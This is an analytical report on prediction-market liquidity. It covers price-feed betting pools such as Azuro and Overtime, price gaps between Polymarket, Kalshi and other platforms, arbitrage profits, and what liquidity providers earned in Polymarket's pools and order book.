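The pool lost only ten cents because almost nobody had a reason to trade with it, so the result shows less about the feed than it seems to. With no ordinary customers to drive away, the best fee was usually 0.5%, the highest the researchers tried. If nobody trades, the price in a pool with λ at 0.84 differs from the market price by 16% of the market's move since the morning. The fund's price therefore had to move about 3% from its opening level before a trader could profit after a 0.5% fee, and it seldom moves that far in a day. The pool did stay close to the market price throughout, which an ordinary pool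 with the same fee would not have done.

Slower feeds did worse. One version updated once an hour or when the price had moved 0.25%, and ran a minute late. In tests with that feed, an ordinary pool lost the least unless the allowed tracking error was above 0.11%, and pools with badly chosen settings lost more than a pool with no feed. A middle version, two seconds late, cut losses effectively. Because of the morning reset, these figures exclude price jumps while the market is closed, which would be the closest equivalent to the sudden jumps of event contracts.

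### Betting pools that use outside odds

Pools with fast price updates already handle about a third of trading on Solana, a fast blockchain, according to *Proprietary AMMs and Ethereum* (mike and maryam, 2026). Professional market makers run those pools, whereas in sports betting, members of the public have put up the money.

Azuro is a system that other companies' betting apps use. Data providers create each event and report its result, according to *Azuro protocol* in the documentation of gamblr.xyz, one such app. Azuro's pool assigns money to each game based on the odds at the start, which limits what it can lose on that game, according to BeInCrypto. Depositors earn from the spread in the odds and, according to Azuro's *LP*, can withdraw at any time with their share of the profit or loss since they joined.

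DefiLlama, a site that tracks money held in blockchain systems, publishes the pool's monthly result, which is total bets minus payouts on winning bets. In 2025 the pool lost money in nine of twelve months, about $839,000 in all. It then made about $889,000 from January to July 2026 and lost $1.03 million from August to October. The pool held $10.16 million in November 2024 and about $50,000 in early December 2026, when it had taken no bets for a month. Its losses account for only a small part of that fall, so depositors must have withdrawn most of the money. These results are before any sharing with apps or data providers, so depositors may have done worse. DefiLlama still lists a lifetime profit of $5.15 million for the pool, although its figures for the separate blockchains don't add up to that.

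Overtime is a sportsbook on several blockchains. In its first version, the odds got worse for a bettor who placed a large bet or backed a team that others already favoured. *Sports Markets V2* (Cvija and Danijel, 2024) proposed removing that adjustment, and the platform's voters agreed. Bettors now get the displayed odds for the whole bet, and the operators may change the odds for the next customer. A cap for each sport and type of bet limits the pool's exposure. The live odds come from data supplied by the company OpticOdds, according to DL Research's *Explore Decentralised Betting*.

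The cap matters a lot in this design. A trader who bets $1,000 at 50 cents when the fair price is 60 cents makes $200 on average. In the LMSR pool with b = 100, the same mispricing costs the pool $2.01 on average, because the price rises as the trader buys.

Overtime's depositors share profits and losses in rounds and can leave when a round ends, according to its governance documents on Goverland. DL News' *Overtime Markets lets sports bettors play as the house* reported in 2024 that depositors in the biggest pool, on the blockchain Arbitrum, had gained 106% in just over a year. Two pools on Optimism had gained 59% and 33%, and two small ones on Base had lost 9% and 7%. Bettors had lost $1.6 million of the $27 million they had wagered, or about 6%.

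By February 2026 that margin had shrunk to 1–2%, according to Danijel (2026) in *SafeBox Fee Reduction & Affiliate Tier Restructuring*. Overtime charged a 2% fee on all betting, so on every $100 of bets the depositors broke even at best and lost $1 at worst. Overtime also took 30% of the profit from each winning round, so a pool that won 3% in one round and lost 3% in the next would end up about 1% down. Danijel wrote that depositors had been losing money for an extended period and that most outsiders had left. Voters cut the fee to 1%, but since July 21, 2026 all the money for the sportsbook has come from Overtime's own treasury, according to DefiLlama.

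These records don't show how much of the loss came from late or mistaken odds. Danijel mainly blamed the fee, but also listed delays, the risk of relying on outside data and being unable to turn away winning bettors. Between the good results and the bad ones, Overtime removed the price adjustment and added live betting and many new kinds of bet, and any of these changes could have reduced the margin. The first year's results may also have been partly luck.

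### When the feed is late or wrong

BetMGM's house rules (2025) let the bookmaker cancel a bet, or settle it at a corrected price, if the odds were an obvious error, for example because they differed materially from the rest of the market. Conventional bookmakers can also limit customers who win too often. An open pool on a blockchain has neither protection. Overtime's founder said in a testimonial for OpticOdds that the delay in getting odds onto the blockchain is unavoidable and that anonymous betting attracts skilled bettors who quickly exploit mistakes.

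The next table shows three pools' average loss from a 10-cent move, without fees. The price-feed pool has a λ of 0.8, so at 50 cents it is as deep as an ordinary constant product pool with five times the money.

| What happens | Ordinary pool, $100 | Price-feed pool, $100 | Ordinary pool, $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside price moves from 50 to 60 cents and the feed is on time | $2.02 | $0.40 | $10.10 |
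| Same move, but arbitrageurs trade before the feed updates and again afterwards | $2.02 | $13.63 | $10.10 |
| Fair price stays at 50 cents, but the feed shows 60 and then returns to 50 | $0 | $10.39 | $0 |

When the feed is late, arbitrageurs buy 75 YES shares from the price-feed pool, raising its price to 60 cents. The feed then catches up and raises the price further to 67 cents, and arbitrageurs profit again by selling YES back to the pool. Small feed errors also add up. By Amini and Feinstein's formula, a pool with λ at 0.8 loses more than an ordinary pool of the same value once the feed's errors fluctuate more than half as much as the price, if the errors and the price are unrelated.

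Delays are longer in sports than in the stock simulation. One commercial service, Sportradar's *OC Live Odds Overview*, refreshes its live odds every 15 to 30 seconds. In the score contest model, the price for a tied game with ten minutes left typically moves 6 to 9 cents in that time, compared with less than 2 cents in one second.

A trader who can see a feed update coming can take more from the pool by trading just before it and reversing the trade just after than by trading only after it. Amini and Feinstein give an example without fees in which λ is 0.6 and the feed wrongly jumps by the equivalent of a move from 50 to 62 cents. Trading only after the update takes about 2.7% of the pool, while trading on both sides of it takes 25.6%. A fee at least as large as the jump in the pool's price removes the extra profit. Delivering a fresh price in the same transaction as the trade also removes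 it, because that leaves no gap to exploit.

Manipulating the source is a separate problem, and is worst when the source is thin. Suppose the feed reads an LMSR pool with b = 100. Pushing that pool from 50 to 60 cents costs a manipulator about $2.04 in overpriced shares, and the false price can be worth up to $10.39 for every $100 in the price-feed pool. If b is 10,000, the push costs about $204, and the attack pays only if the price-feed pool holds more than about $2,000. Amini and Feinstein consider manipulation less of a danger for stocks because the outside market is deep and regulators watch it, but few event contracts have such a market.

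They also suggest reducing λ as the last update gets older, so that the pool gradually goes back to setting its price from its own trades. This would limit the damage if a feed stopped working, but it would help less if the feed sent wrong prices on time.

### Which events suit a copied price

A fast, accurate price feed can still be for a different question from the pool's. If a pool on New York's temperature copies the price from a market that uses a different weather station, anyone who has read both sets of rules can bet against the pool, and the next update won't correct the mistake.

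Forecasters also learn nothing new from a copied price, since they can read the source. The price-feed pool with λ at 0.8 does reward new information. A trader who learns before the outside market does that the chance is 60% rather than 50% can make $9.06 from it, compared with $2.02 from an ordinary pool of the same value. This roughly matches the argument for copying, which promised that little of the subsidy would go to public information and more to private. But a trader who only sees the new outside price a moment before the feed updates makes the same $9.06, and the pool's software can't distinguish the two traders. Amini and Feinstein acknowledge that their design protects only against stale prices, and that it gives people who know more about the future a deeper market to trade in.

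Many questions have no outside price to copy, including most of the obscure ones that need a subsidy. Combinations of events have the same problem. Overtime prices a parlay by multiplying the odds of its parts, so a parlay on two results with a 60% chance each costs 36 cents before any margin. If the two usually happen together, the real chance might be 50%, and there may be no outside price for the combination to reveal the mistake.

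The design therefore fits events with a deep outside market in the same contract, such as a major football match before kick-off or a national election that a busy exchange lists under the same rules. It could also fit a short-term Bitcoin contract if the pool's software can read the Bitcoin price as quickly as traders can. In all of these cases, the operator gets a cheap place for customers to bet but little or no new forecasting information. During a live game, the design works only if the price feed keeps up with the fastest bettors.

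A sponsor who wants a forecast can still copy the outside price once, when the pool opens. In the earlier example of an event that everyone else thought 90% likely, this would have saved $36.81. After that, the ordinary formula applies, and a late feed can no longer cost the pool money.

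## Measured price gaps between platforms

The examples so far have mostly used a 10-cent gap between a market and the outside price. On real platforms, markets on the same event usually differ by less, but many of the gaps last almost as long as the markets do.

To measure price gaps between platforms, Gebele and Matthes started with 102,275 events that ten platforms listed between 2018 and August 2025. They left out sports, play-money sites such as Manifold, and betting systems such as Azuro, whose prices copy outside odds by design.

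Platforms have no common label for events, so the hard part was identifying markets on the same question. Software first discarded pairs on different subjects or with dates that didn't overlap. For each market, it then picked the 20 others with the most similar descriptions, and language models read the rules to decide whether the two markets in each pair would always resolve the same way. One person labelled 1,000 candidate pairs and a further 1,000 harder cases, and these labels closely matched the software's. The false-match rate was below 2%.

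About 6% of the events had a related market on another platform. This includes pairs in which one answer only implies the other, such as J.D. Vance winning the 2028 election and a Republican winning it. Only about 8% of Polymarket's markets and 2% of Kalshi's had an exact equivalent elsewhere. The questions that do have a match are mostly prominent and slow to resolve. Linked markets typically ran for several weeks, while the median market in the data lasted just over a day. Overlap is growing. Before late 2022, six-week periods rarely had more than 100 matched pairs, but by 2025 they often had 1,200 to 1,500.

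### How large the gaps are

Gebele and Matthes could reconstruct prices and trading costs for seven of the ten platforms. They assumed a one-cent spread on most order books and fees ranging from zero on Polymarket's order book to 1.5% on Kalshi and 6% on Futuur. For the 1,000 sets of related markets with the most trading, they measured how far the price of a guaranteed $1 was from $1 after these costs. Even in these markets, the typical gap was 2% to 4%, or 2 to 4 cents on a pair of shares that pays $1.

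Equivalent markets fell into two main groups. In the first, a profitable gap existed almost the whole time, usually because one platform's price stayed above the other's throughout. In the second, a profitable gap almost never existed, often because a platform's fees, such as Futuur's 6% fee, were larger than the difference in prices.

The largest gaps were far above 4%. In a simulation that started in 2022, a trader always bought the equivalent pair with the highest yearly return and held it until it resolved. The trader made 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades, which works out to about 19% per trade, or a gap of roughly 16 cents. This result may be too high, because always picking the most extreme gap also picks any outdated prices in the data, and the simulation deducts fees and spreads but doesn't check how many shares were on offer.

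### The 2024 presidential election

Prices also differed between platforms in the busiest market in the data, the 2024 US presidential election. Trading volume was about $3.3 billion on Polymarket and over $1 billion on Kalshi, and neither platform charged trading fees on its contract. Before the television networks called the result, the two platforms' prices for a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average after trading costs, and at times by as much as 7 cents for a sustained period.

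Polymarket's contract paid if the networks called the race for Trump, and Kalshi's paid if he was inaugurated. If Trump had won but died before the inauguration, for example, a trader holding YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would have collected $2 instead of $1, and a trader holding the opposite pair would have collected nothing.

The 3 cents were therefore close to a guaranteed profit only when Polymarket had the lower price. When its price was higher, part of the gap was justified. If there was a 1% chance that the networks' winner would not take office, a Polymarket YES was worth about 1 cent more than a Kalshi YES. A trader who bought a Kalshi YES and a Polymarket NO for 97 cents in total would then have made 2 cents on average, with a 1% chance of losing the full 97 cents.

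The rules also affected when traders would be paid. YES on Polymarket would pay soon after the networks called the race if Trump won, while NO on Kalshi would pay only after the inauguration on January 20 if he lost. Gebele and Matthes put the yearly return on the gap anywhere from single digits to several hundred percent, depending on which date they assumed. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) makes the more general point that each half of a trade across Polymarket and Kalshi settles by its own platform's procedure. The paper has not yet matched individual events across the two platforms, so it gives no typical delay between the payouts.

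Such differences are easy to miss. Gebele and Matthes' software and the person checking its work both classed the two New York temperature markets as the same question, even though the markets rely on different weather stations. Gebele and Matthes found no conflicts between the stated rules of the other equivalent markets, or between their results where these were available.

### How much of this is thin volume?

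The smallest gap worth correcting falls with the square root of market depth. If gaps persisted only because correcting them was not worth the effort, a market 100 times as deep should have a gap a tenth as large, and a market with billions of dollars of trading should have a gap of a small fraction of a cent.

Gaps narrowed as trading increased, but slowly, and the typical gap in the busiest markets was still 2% to 4%. Polymarket's 2024 presidential market showed a similar pattern. Tsang and Yang (2026) studied every trade in that market in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*. According to Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, they found that the effect of a trade of a given size on the price fell by more than a factor of ten over the campaign, and that gaps between related contracts also narrowed.

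The study by Gebele and Matthes provides limited evidence about thin markets. They measured volume rather than depth, and they drew their price comparison from the 1,000 busiest sets of markets, so gaps on obscure questions could be much larger than 4%.

Higher volume probably narrows price gaps without closing them because it reduces only some of the obstacles to arbitrage. The time it takes to place an order is fixed for each trade, so it matters less when there are 10,000 shares to buy than when there are 40. Fees, interest and the risk that the two contracts resolve differently grow with the number of shares, so a deeper market doesn't reduce them per share.

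### Fees and locked-up money

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee as 0.07 × p × (1 − p) per share, which is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and about 0.6 cents at 90. Polymarket's current top rate is 1.25 cents per share at a price of 50 cents. Someone who accepted offers on both platforms near that price would pay 3 cents in fees for each pair of shares, so a gap of up to 3 cents would not be worth trading on. Neither platform charged fees on the election market, so fees cannot explain the gap there.

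Even without fees, tying up money until the question resolves is a cost. A trader who holds a YES and a NO on the same platform can usually swap them for $1 immediately, but a YES on Polymarket and a NO on Kalshi can't be swapped, so the trader has to wait for the result or hope that the prices converge and then sell both.

Suppose the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the question resolves in six months. The pair pays $1 at resolution and has to return at least 2.5%, so the trader will pay at most $1/1.025, or 97.6 cents. A gap of about 2.4 cents can therefore last even if every trader knows about it and neither platform charges fees. The table shows the gap that the delay until resolution would allow by itself at two interest rates.

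| Time until payout | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 3 months | 1.2 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 6 months | 2.4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 9.1 cents |

For a six-month question near 50 cents, the fees above and interest at 5% together allow a gap of more than 5 cents.

There is evidence that traders demand a return for waiting. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price would make about 4.2% by waiting most of a year, roughly what a savings product might pay, so the price didn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the event.

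They then collected Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days without a large reversal later. The prices of the most expensive of these contracts implied a yearly return of about 3% to 7%, depending on the cutoff used. Some of that return may compensate for remaining doubts about the result, in which case the return for waiting alone is lower. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the further away their payout was, and correcting for the return for waiting removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency.

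Platforms can reduce this cost by paying interest. Polymarket pays 4% on positions in some long-running markets, and Kalshi pays interest on customers' balances. In the same study, near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, although the platforms differ in many other ways. If both halves of a pair earned 4% and the trader could get 5% elsewhere, a six-month wait would justify a gap of only about half a cent.

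In the election market, interest lost while waiting for the payout explains a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. Kalshi opened its contract on October 4, 2024, 108 days before the inauguration. At 5% a year, interest over that period would explain a gap of 1.5 cents, half of the average. That amount shrank as the inauguration approached, and it never came close to explaining a gap of 7 cents.

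### Separate groups of customers

Only a trader with money on both platforms can close a price gap between them, and many people can't legally use both. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compares nine places to bet on the 2024 election: Polymarket, Kalshi, the British exchange Betfair and six bookmakers. During the campaign, US residents could not legally use Betfair or offshore crypto platforms, and Kalshi served mainly Americans. Kalshi also requires named accounts and limits the size of positions.

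The highest and lowest of these prices at any moment were 6.2 percentage points apart on average. This gap is not comparable with the 3 cents between Polymarket and Kalshi because it is the range across up to nine prices, most of them from bookmakers that seldom changed their odds. Aktuğ and Torul also did not remove the bookmakers' profit margins from the prices.

The price range across platforms averaged 7.2 points before Kalshi opened its election contract and 4.2 points afterwards. Adding a price can't narrow the range at a given moment, so the other prices must have moved closer together. After allowing for volatility and for how close the race was, the drop was 3.2 points. Kalshi, a legal American exchange, may have let in traders who kept prices in line. But the election was also getting closer, so arbitrage locked up money for less time, and the study can't separate the two effects.

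Gebele and Matthes think separate customer groups partly explain the election gap. But they point out that many traders followed the same news and that the two groups overlapped, so someone should have been able to close the gap. Their data don't include how much money those traders had or were willing to leave on a foreign crypto platform.

### Which platform's price moves first

A liquidity provider loses money on a price gap when the outside price has moved first and the provider's price is out of date. One would need to know which platform's price followed the other's to tell whether Polymarket's or Kalshi's market makers were losing money on the election gap.

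Ng and colleagues compared Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and Robinhood during the 2024 election. According to Nechepurenko, they found that Polymarket's prices predicted Kalshi's later prices and not the other way round, but that the two platforms' prices still stayed apart for long periods. They also found that when large trades were mostly on one side, prices tended to move in that direction afterwards.

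Aktuğ and Torul estimated each platform's information share, the part of the lasting movement in the common price that starts on that platform. From January to November 2024, Polymarket's share was about 47% and Betfair's was 37%, and no bookmaker had more than 11%. After Kalshi entered in October, Polymarket had 44% and Kalshi 41%.

Which platform led also depended on the time scale. With five-minute prices, Polymarket's share was 43% and Betfair's was 28%. With hourly prices, Polymarket's share fell to 12% and Betfair's rose to 43%. Before July, when Polymarket was smaller, Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill led. These numbers are all very imprecise. In one version of the calculation, the 90% confidence interval for Polymarket's share ran from 2% to 84%.

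Aktuğ and Torul attribute the change in leadership with time scale to Polymarket's pool updating its price instantly but being shallow, while Betfair's order book is slower and deeper. That explanation doesn't fit well, because Polymarket had moved from a pool to an order book after 2022. They acknowledge that Polymarket also matched orders but treat it as a pool throughout. The change in leadership may still be real but have another cause.

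If Polymarket did lead, makers on Kalshi had stale offers for the minutes it took Kalshi's price to follow. A researcher who used Kalshi as the outside price would see the gap as a mistake on Polymarket and wrongly assign the loss to makers there.

The platform that moves first is also not necessarily the most accurate. In a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, cited by Nechepurenko, 93% of PredictIt markets predicted better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The ranking is rough because the platforms listed different questions, some harder than others. It is still a reason not to treat Polymarket's price as the fair price just because other prices follow it.

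### The $40 million taken inside Polymarket

The best-known figure for arbitrage in prediction markets covers only inconsistent prices within Polymarket, so it doesn't measure gaps between platforms. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket's blockchain records for traders who had locked in a profit from these inconsistencies between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimated the total profit at $39.6 million.

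| Where the prices conflicted | What traders did | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | Bought YES and NO for less than $1 together | $5.9 million |
| One yes-or-no question | Created a YES and a NO for $1 and sold them for more | $4.7 million |
| A question with several outcomes | Bought NO on the outcomes | $17.3 million |
| A question with several outcomes | Bought YES on the outcomes | $11.1 million |
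| A question with several outcomes | Sold YES or NO on the outcomes | $0.6 million |
| Two related questions | Combined shares from both | $0.1 million |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the published total.)

Buying NO shares was the most profitable method. Suppose three candidates are running and their YES shares cost 50, 35 and 20 cents, or $1.05 in total. The three NO shares then cost 50, 65 and 80 cents, or $1.95. Two of the three candidates must lose, so the NO shares pay $2 and the trader makes 5 cents.

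The ten most successful accounts made $8.2 million of the total, and the top one made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions. Polymarket charged no trading fees in that period, so the same trades would earn less today in markets where it now charges takers.

The estimate depends on a broad definition of arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues treated all of a user's purchases within about an hour as one trade, because a trader who buys two shares in an order book can't be sure of getting both at once. Their method also counts it as arbitrage when someone bought YES at 45 cents on a hunch, watched the price rise, and bought NO at 40 cents half an hour later to lock in the gain, even though that person risked a loss in between.

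The method would also count some market making as arbitrage. If a maker offers to buy YES at 49 cents and NO at 49 cents, and both offers are accepted within the hour, the maker pays 98 cents for the pair. The method records 2 cents of arbitrage profit, but the maker has earned the spread. The $5.9 million in the first row could therefore include money that liquidity providers made, though the published figures don't show how much.

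### Gaps during basketball games

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, used order book offers instead of past trades. They recorded more than 75 million snapshots of Polymarket's order books for 173 NBA games in February and March 2026, checking each market about every four seconds.

The study found only seven moments in 3,042 markets when someone could have bought or sold both sides of the same question at a profit. The median gap lasted 3.6 seconds, about as short as its method could detect. Investing at most $100 each time would have earned $210 in total.

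Saguillo and colleagues, by contrast, found at least one such opportunity in 7,051 of 17,218 yes-or-no questions, or 41%. The later date and the choice of sport could explain part of the difference, but the methods also differ a great deal. Saguillo and colleagues used the average price of completed trades and carried it forward for up to two and a half hours if nobody traded. A YES price from two o'clock could therefore be compared with a NO price from noon, and a price change caused by news in between would look like arbitrage.

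Polymarket's order book also makes true gaps of this kind unlikely. The exchange automatically displays an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60. If the cheapest YES on sale costs 42 cents, buying YES and NO together costs $1.02, which is $1 plus the spread. So many of the opportunities in the trade data probably never existed as offers that someone could accept at the same time.

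Gaps between related questions on the same game were more common. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a bet on that margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. When it did, a trader could bet on the favourite to win and on the underdog to either win or lose by exactly one point. At least one of the two bets had to pay $1, and both would pay if the favourite won by exactly one point.

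Cheng and colleagues found 290 gaps of this type, 279 of them during play and most of those near the end of games. They lasted a median of 16 seconds and offered a median return of about 1%. The double payout did not happen in any of them.

These gaps offered very little profit. In 77% of them, a trader could not have invested even $100 at the best prices, and the average amount available was 14.8 pairs, which would earn about 15 cents at a profit of about 1 cent per pair. A trader who took all 290 would have made $560 by investing up to $100 in each, or $2,033 without that limit. Polymarket charged no fees on these markets at the time, and a fee of half a cent per share would have eliminated the median profit.

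Thin order books let gaps open here but also limited the profit available from them. Of the seven gaps that each occurred within a single market, the three in point-spread markets offered $194 in capped profit, compared with $5 for the three in the much busier markets on who would win. Most of the $194 came from one lopsided game in which market makers had withdrawn, so this comparison is weak evidence about busy and quiet markets in general.

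### Whose money the arbitrageur takes

An arbitrageur's profit can come from another trader who paid too much, as in the earlier example of the pool and the overconfident fan, so total arbitrage profits should not be counted as liquidity providers' losses.

In the three-candidate example also, if supporters of an outsider have pushed the price of a YES share from 15 to 20 cents, the arbitrageur's 5 cents come from those supporters. A maker who sold them the shares would have profited as well. In Saguillo and colleagues' data, buying NO earned the most, as one would expect if many traders overpay for YES.

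In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that people bet too much on YES in markets that mostly resolve NO. The money makers earn from these bets helps cover their losses to better-informed traders, so a maker can lose to some customers and still profit overall.

Arbitrage profits can also understate liquidity providers' losses. A trader who sees YES at 60 cents on one platform and buys it at 50 on another, without buying the matching NO, takes as much from the provider on average as an arbitrageur would. A search for completed pairs will miss this trade because it has no matching NO purchase. Estimating the losses directly requires data on the providers' own trades and the prices at which their shares settled.

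### What prices leave out

For order books, Gebele and Matthes used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers and generally assumed a one-cent spread. Suppose the best offers on one platform are to buy YES at 34 cents and sell it at 40, and on another they are 44 and 50. The midpoints are 10 cents apart, but a trader would pay 40 cents for YES on the first platform and 56 cents for NO on the second, for a profit of 4 cents. With the one-cent assumption, the profit would appear to be about 9 cents.

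The one-cent figure is reasonable for a presidential election but not for every market. Cheng and colleagues found a median spread of 3.9% before basketball games and 10.3% during them. Gebele and Matthes left out sports markets, but other quiet markets could easily have spreads as wide. Part of a measured gap of 2% to 4% may therefore have been impossible to collect, particularly outside the few busiest markets.

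The profit available from a price gap depends on the number of shares on offer as well as the size of the gap. A 3-cent gap is worth $1.50 on 50 shares and $30,000 on a million, so a price chart alone can't show whether traders ignored a large profit or a trivial one. For the Polymarket–Kalshi election gap, Gebele and Matthes assumed that a trade would not move the price because both order books were deep.

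Even the size shown in an order book may not be available. Its owner can cancel before another order arrives, and in a trade across two platforms, one half can go through while the other fails. Cheng and colleagues removed 30 of their 37 original single-market gaps because they appeared after the game had ended, when most makers had withdrawn and only old offers remained. They argue that nobody could have traded against those offers, but they infer this from the state of the book, and only sending real orders would have settled the question. If some of the offers were still open, they belonged to makers who had left and forgotten to cancel, and who therefore stood to lose money on stale prices.

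## What liquidity providers earned in pools and in order books

Polymarket has used both pools and an order book, and its blockchain records show what each liquidity provider put in and took out. *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets* (Singh, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compared providers' results under the two systems. Gebele and Matthes, whose price-gap study the last section describes, supervised the thesis.

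Polymarket launched in 2020 with a constant product pool for each market. Bettors paid the pool's depositors a 2% fee on every trade, according to the law firm DLA Piper's (2022) summary of a US regulator's order against the platform. Singh found that market creators could set the fee and that some charged up to 9%. Singh and *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) both date the change to an order book to late 2022, while Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, dates it to 2021. Polymarket now matches offers on its own computers and uses the blockchain only to exchange the money and shares. Singh's pool records run until November 2024, so they include some activity after the change.

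### What depositors earned in the pools

Singh found 2,643 pools and about 3,000 depositors. The thesis calculates each depositor's profit as their fees minus the impermanent loss on their withdrawals.

| Group | Made money | Lost money | About even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,041 depositors | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 554 depositors who earned at least $10 in fees | 37% | 63% | – |
| 18,012 individual stakes (one depositor in one pool) | 24% | 45% | 31% |
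| 3,924 stakes that earned at least $10 in fees | 31% | 69% | – |

The busiest pools paid liquidity providers an average of nearly $25,000 in fees, but average losses exceeded average fees at every level of trading volume. Since extra trading doesn't by itself make a pool lose more, losses probably rose with volume because popular markets also attracted larger deposits. With a 2% fee, a pool that opens at 50 cents and stays open until the outcome is known needs trading worth 50 times its deposits to break even.

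The share of deposits that made a profit stayed about the same or fell as people left their money in for longer.

The depositor who collected the most in fees took in about $131,000 across 423 markets and had about $489,000 of impermanent loss. All ten of the highest fee earners lost money overall. Together they collected $578,000 in fees and lost $1.97 million, or about $3.40 for every dollar of fees. The ten most profitable depositors made about $31,000 in total. The best result was a profit of $8,600 from a single pool, on whether Ethereum would change its transaction fees by August 5, 2021.

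### What the profitable depositors did

Most of the profitable depositors joined late, and the median one entered when one outcome's price was already about 81 cents. Singh's explanation is that a price near 80 cents has less room to move than one at 50 cents.

Late entrants may appear so often among the winners for a different reason, which is that their losses are usually small and occasionally large. A depositor who pays in $100 at a price of 80 cents puts 25 YES and 100 NO shares into the pool, worth $40, and gets the other 75 YES shares back. If they stay until the end, the impermanent loss is $25 if the event happens and $100 if it doesn't. If the event has an 80% chance, as the price implies, the average loss is $40, the full value of the stake. Someone who puts in $40 at 50 cents also loses $40 on average. But with $30 in fees, the late entrant would make $5 four times out of five,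 while the early entrant would always lose $10. A sample of winners will therefore contain many late entrants even if entering late is no better on average.

Profitable depositors also tended to leave before the market resolved. Their combined holdings dropped steeply towards the end and were close to zero at resolution. Leaving early reduces the average loss. In the score contest model, skipping the last quarter of the pool's life halves it, though the depositor also misses any late rush of fees. Singh gives entry prices and exit times only for depositors who made money, so it's impossible to tell from the thesis how many others did the same and lost money.

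Some accounts added money to a pool for only a few minutes around a trade. Blockchain transactions are often visible shortly before they go through, so an account could see a large bet coming, deposit just before it, collect most of the fee and withdraw. Suppose a pool holds $1,000 and a bettor is about to pay a $4 fee. An account that adds $9,000 for that one trade takes $3.60 and leaves 40 cents for the other depositors, who would otherwise have received the full $4. The bettor gets a slightly better price because the pool is deeper.

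Singh counted about 30,000 cases in which an account added money and withdrew all of it within five minutes. These deposits earned about $15,000 in total, an average of 50 cents each. The count probably misses some cases, but $15,000 is small next to the roughly $1 million in fees that went to stakes earning at least $10. This tactic therefore explains little of the other depositors' losses. Many of the accounts that roughly broke even had used it and earned almost nothing.

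### Sponsors who cannot leave

Manifold's sponsors can't use the second and third of these tactics. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that people used to subsidise a market, bet in it and then withdraw the subsidy to make their profit graphs look better, so Manifold barred withdrawals before the question resolves. It also adds each new subsidy to the pool slowly and at random times.

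Manifold's help pages give no totals for sponsors' losses, so the typical loss has to be calculated from the pool's formula. According to an older Manifold page, a subsidy of 100 mana puts 100 YES and 100 NO shares in the pool. If traders move the price from 50% to 90% and the event happens, the pool has 33.3 YES shares left, and the sponsor gets back 33 mana before fees. If the event doesn't happen, the pool has 300 NO shares and the sponsor makes a profit of 200 mana. If the true chance is 90%, the sponsor gets back 60 mana on average, a loss of 40 mana.

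### What makers earned in the order book

For the order book, Singh's thesis covers more than 1.2 million matched transactions in 3,100 markets. Some people who post offers only want to bet, so Singh counted an account as a maker only if it traded in at least five markets and made at least two purchases and two sales in each. Of the 787 accounts that qualified, 599, or 76%, made money from the spread. Counting each maker's trading in each market separately, 70% of the 21,123 cases were profitable.

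Singh estimated the spread by pairing each maker's purchases and sales made within an hour of each other. The average price difference over about 59,000 pairs was 2.3 cents a share.

These results leave out Polymarket's payments for keeping offers in the book, because the platform doesn't publish them by market. The payments totaled about $9.3 million between November 2023 and July 2025. More than 46,000 accounts received them, and the top five got 22% of the money.

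Some of the largest makers earned about as much from rewards as from the spread, or more. One account made $286,100 from the spread and $264,700 in rewards. Another made $36,200 from the spread and $145,900 in rewards. Polymarket paid these rewards out of its own budget, so it had taken over part of the cost of liquidity from depositors.

One account in the thesis's rankings for both systems made about $1,700 from 184 pools and $101,500 from the spread in 89 order-book markets. This comparison holds the trader constant, but it covers only one account, and the order-book markets may have been much busier.

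### Whether the comparison is fair

The headline figures, 26% of depositors and 76% of makers, make order books look about three times as good as pools for liquidity providers. Several differences between the two calculations exaggerate that advantage, and the results don't show how much of it would remain if both were calculated the same way.

The pool figure includes most of what depositors lost to better-informed traders, while the order-book figure leaves out much of that loss. The pool figure counts impermanent loss, which is different from LVR but should have about the same average over many deposits. For order books, when a maker had bought more shares than they sold, Singh assumed that they sold the rest at the last traded price, to separate the spread from the maker's luck with the result. Suppose a maker buys 100 YES shares at 50 cents, the last trade is at 52, and the event doesn't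 happen. This method gives a profit of $2, although the maker lost $50.

The problem is smaller if the last trade came after the result was known, since the price would then be close to $0 or $1. But it could matter a great deal, because Bartlett and O'Hara found in Polymarket's records that the median maker kept the whole position until settlement.

The most profitable maker in the thesis made 15,179 purchases and 680 sales. The trade counts alone are not enough to tell whether it earned the spread by buying both YES and NO or held large bets on one side.

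Singh also selected the two groups differently. The pool figures include everyone with a result, even people who deposited a few dollars once. The makers had to trade in both directions in several markets, which excludes anyone who bought on one side, lost money and left. Requiring $10 in fees raised the share of profitable depositors from 26% to 37%, so a stricter test like the one for makers might have raised it further.

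The pool and order-book data also cover different periods. The pools operated mostly before late 2022, when Polymarket was small. The order-book data include the 2024 presidential election, and Polymarket handled more than $9 billion of trading that year. A busier platform gives makers more customers who aren't especially well informed, whatever the trading system. After the change to an order book, arbitrageurs could also trade the remaining pools against its live prices. Singh doesn't report results for those pools separately.

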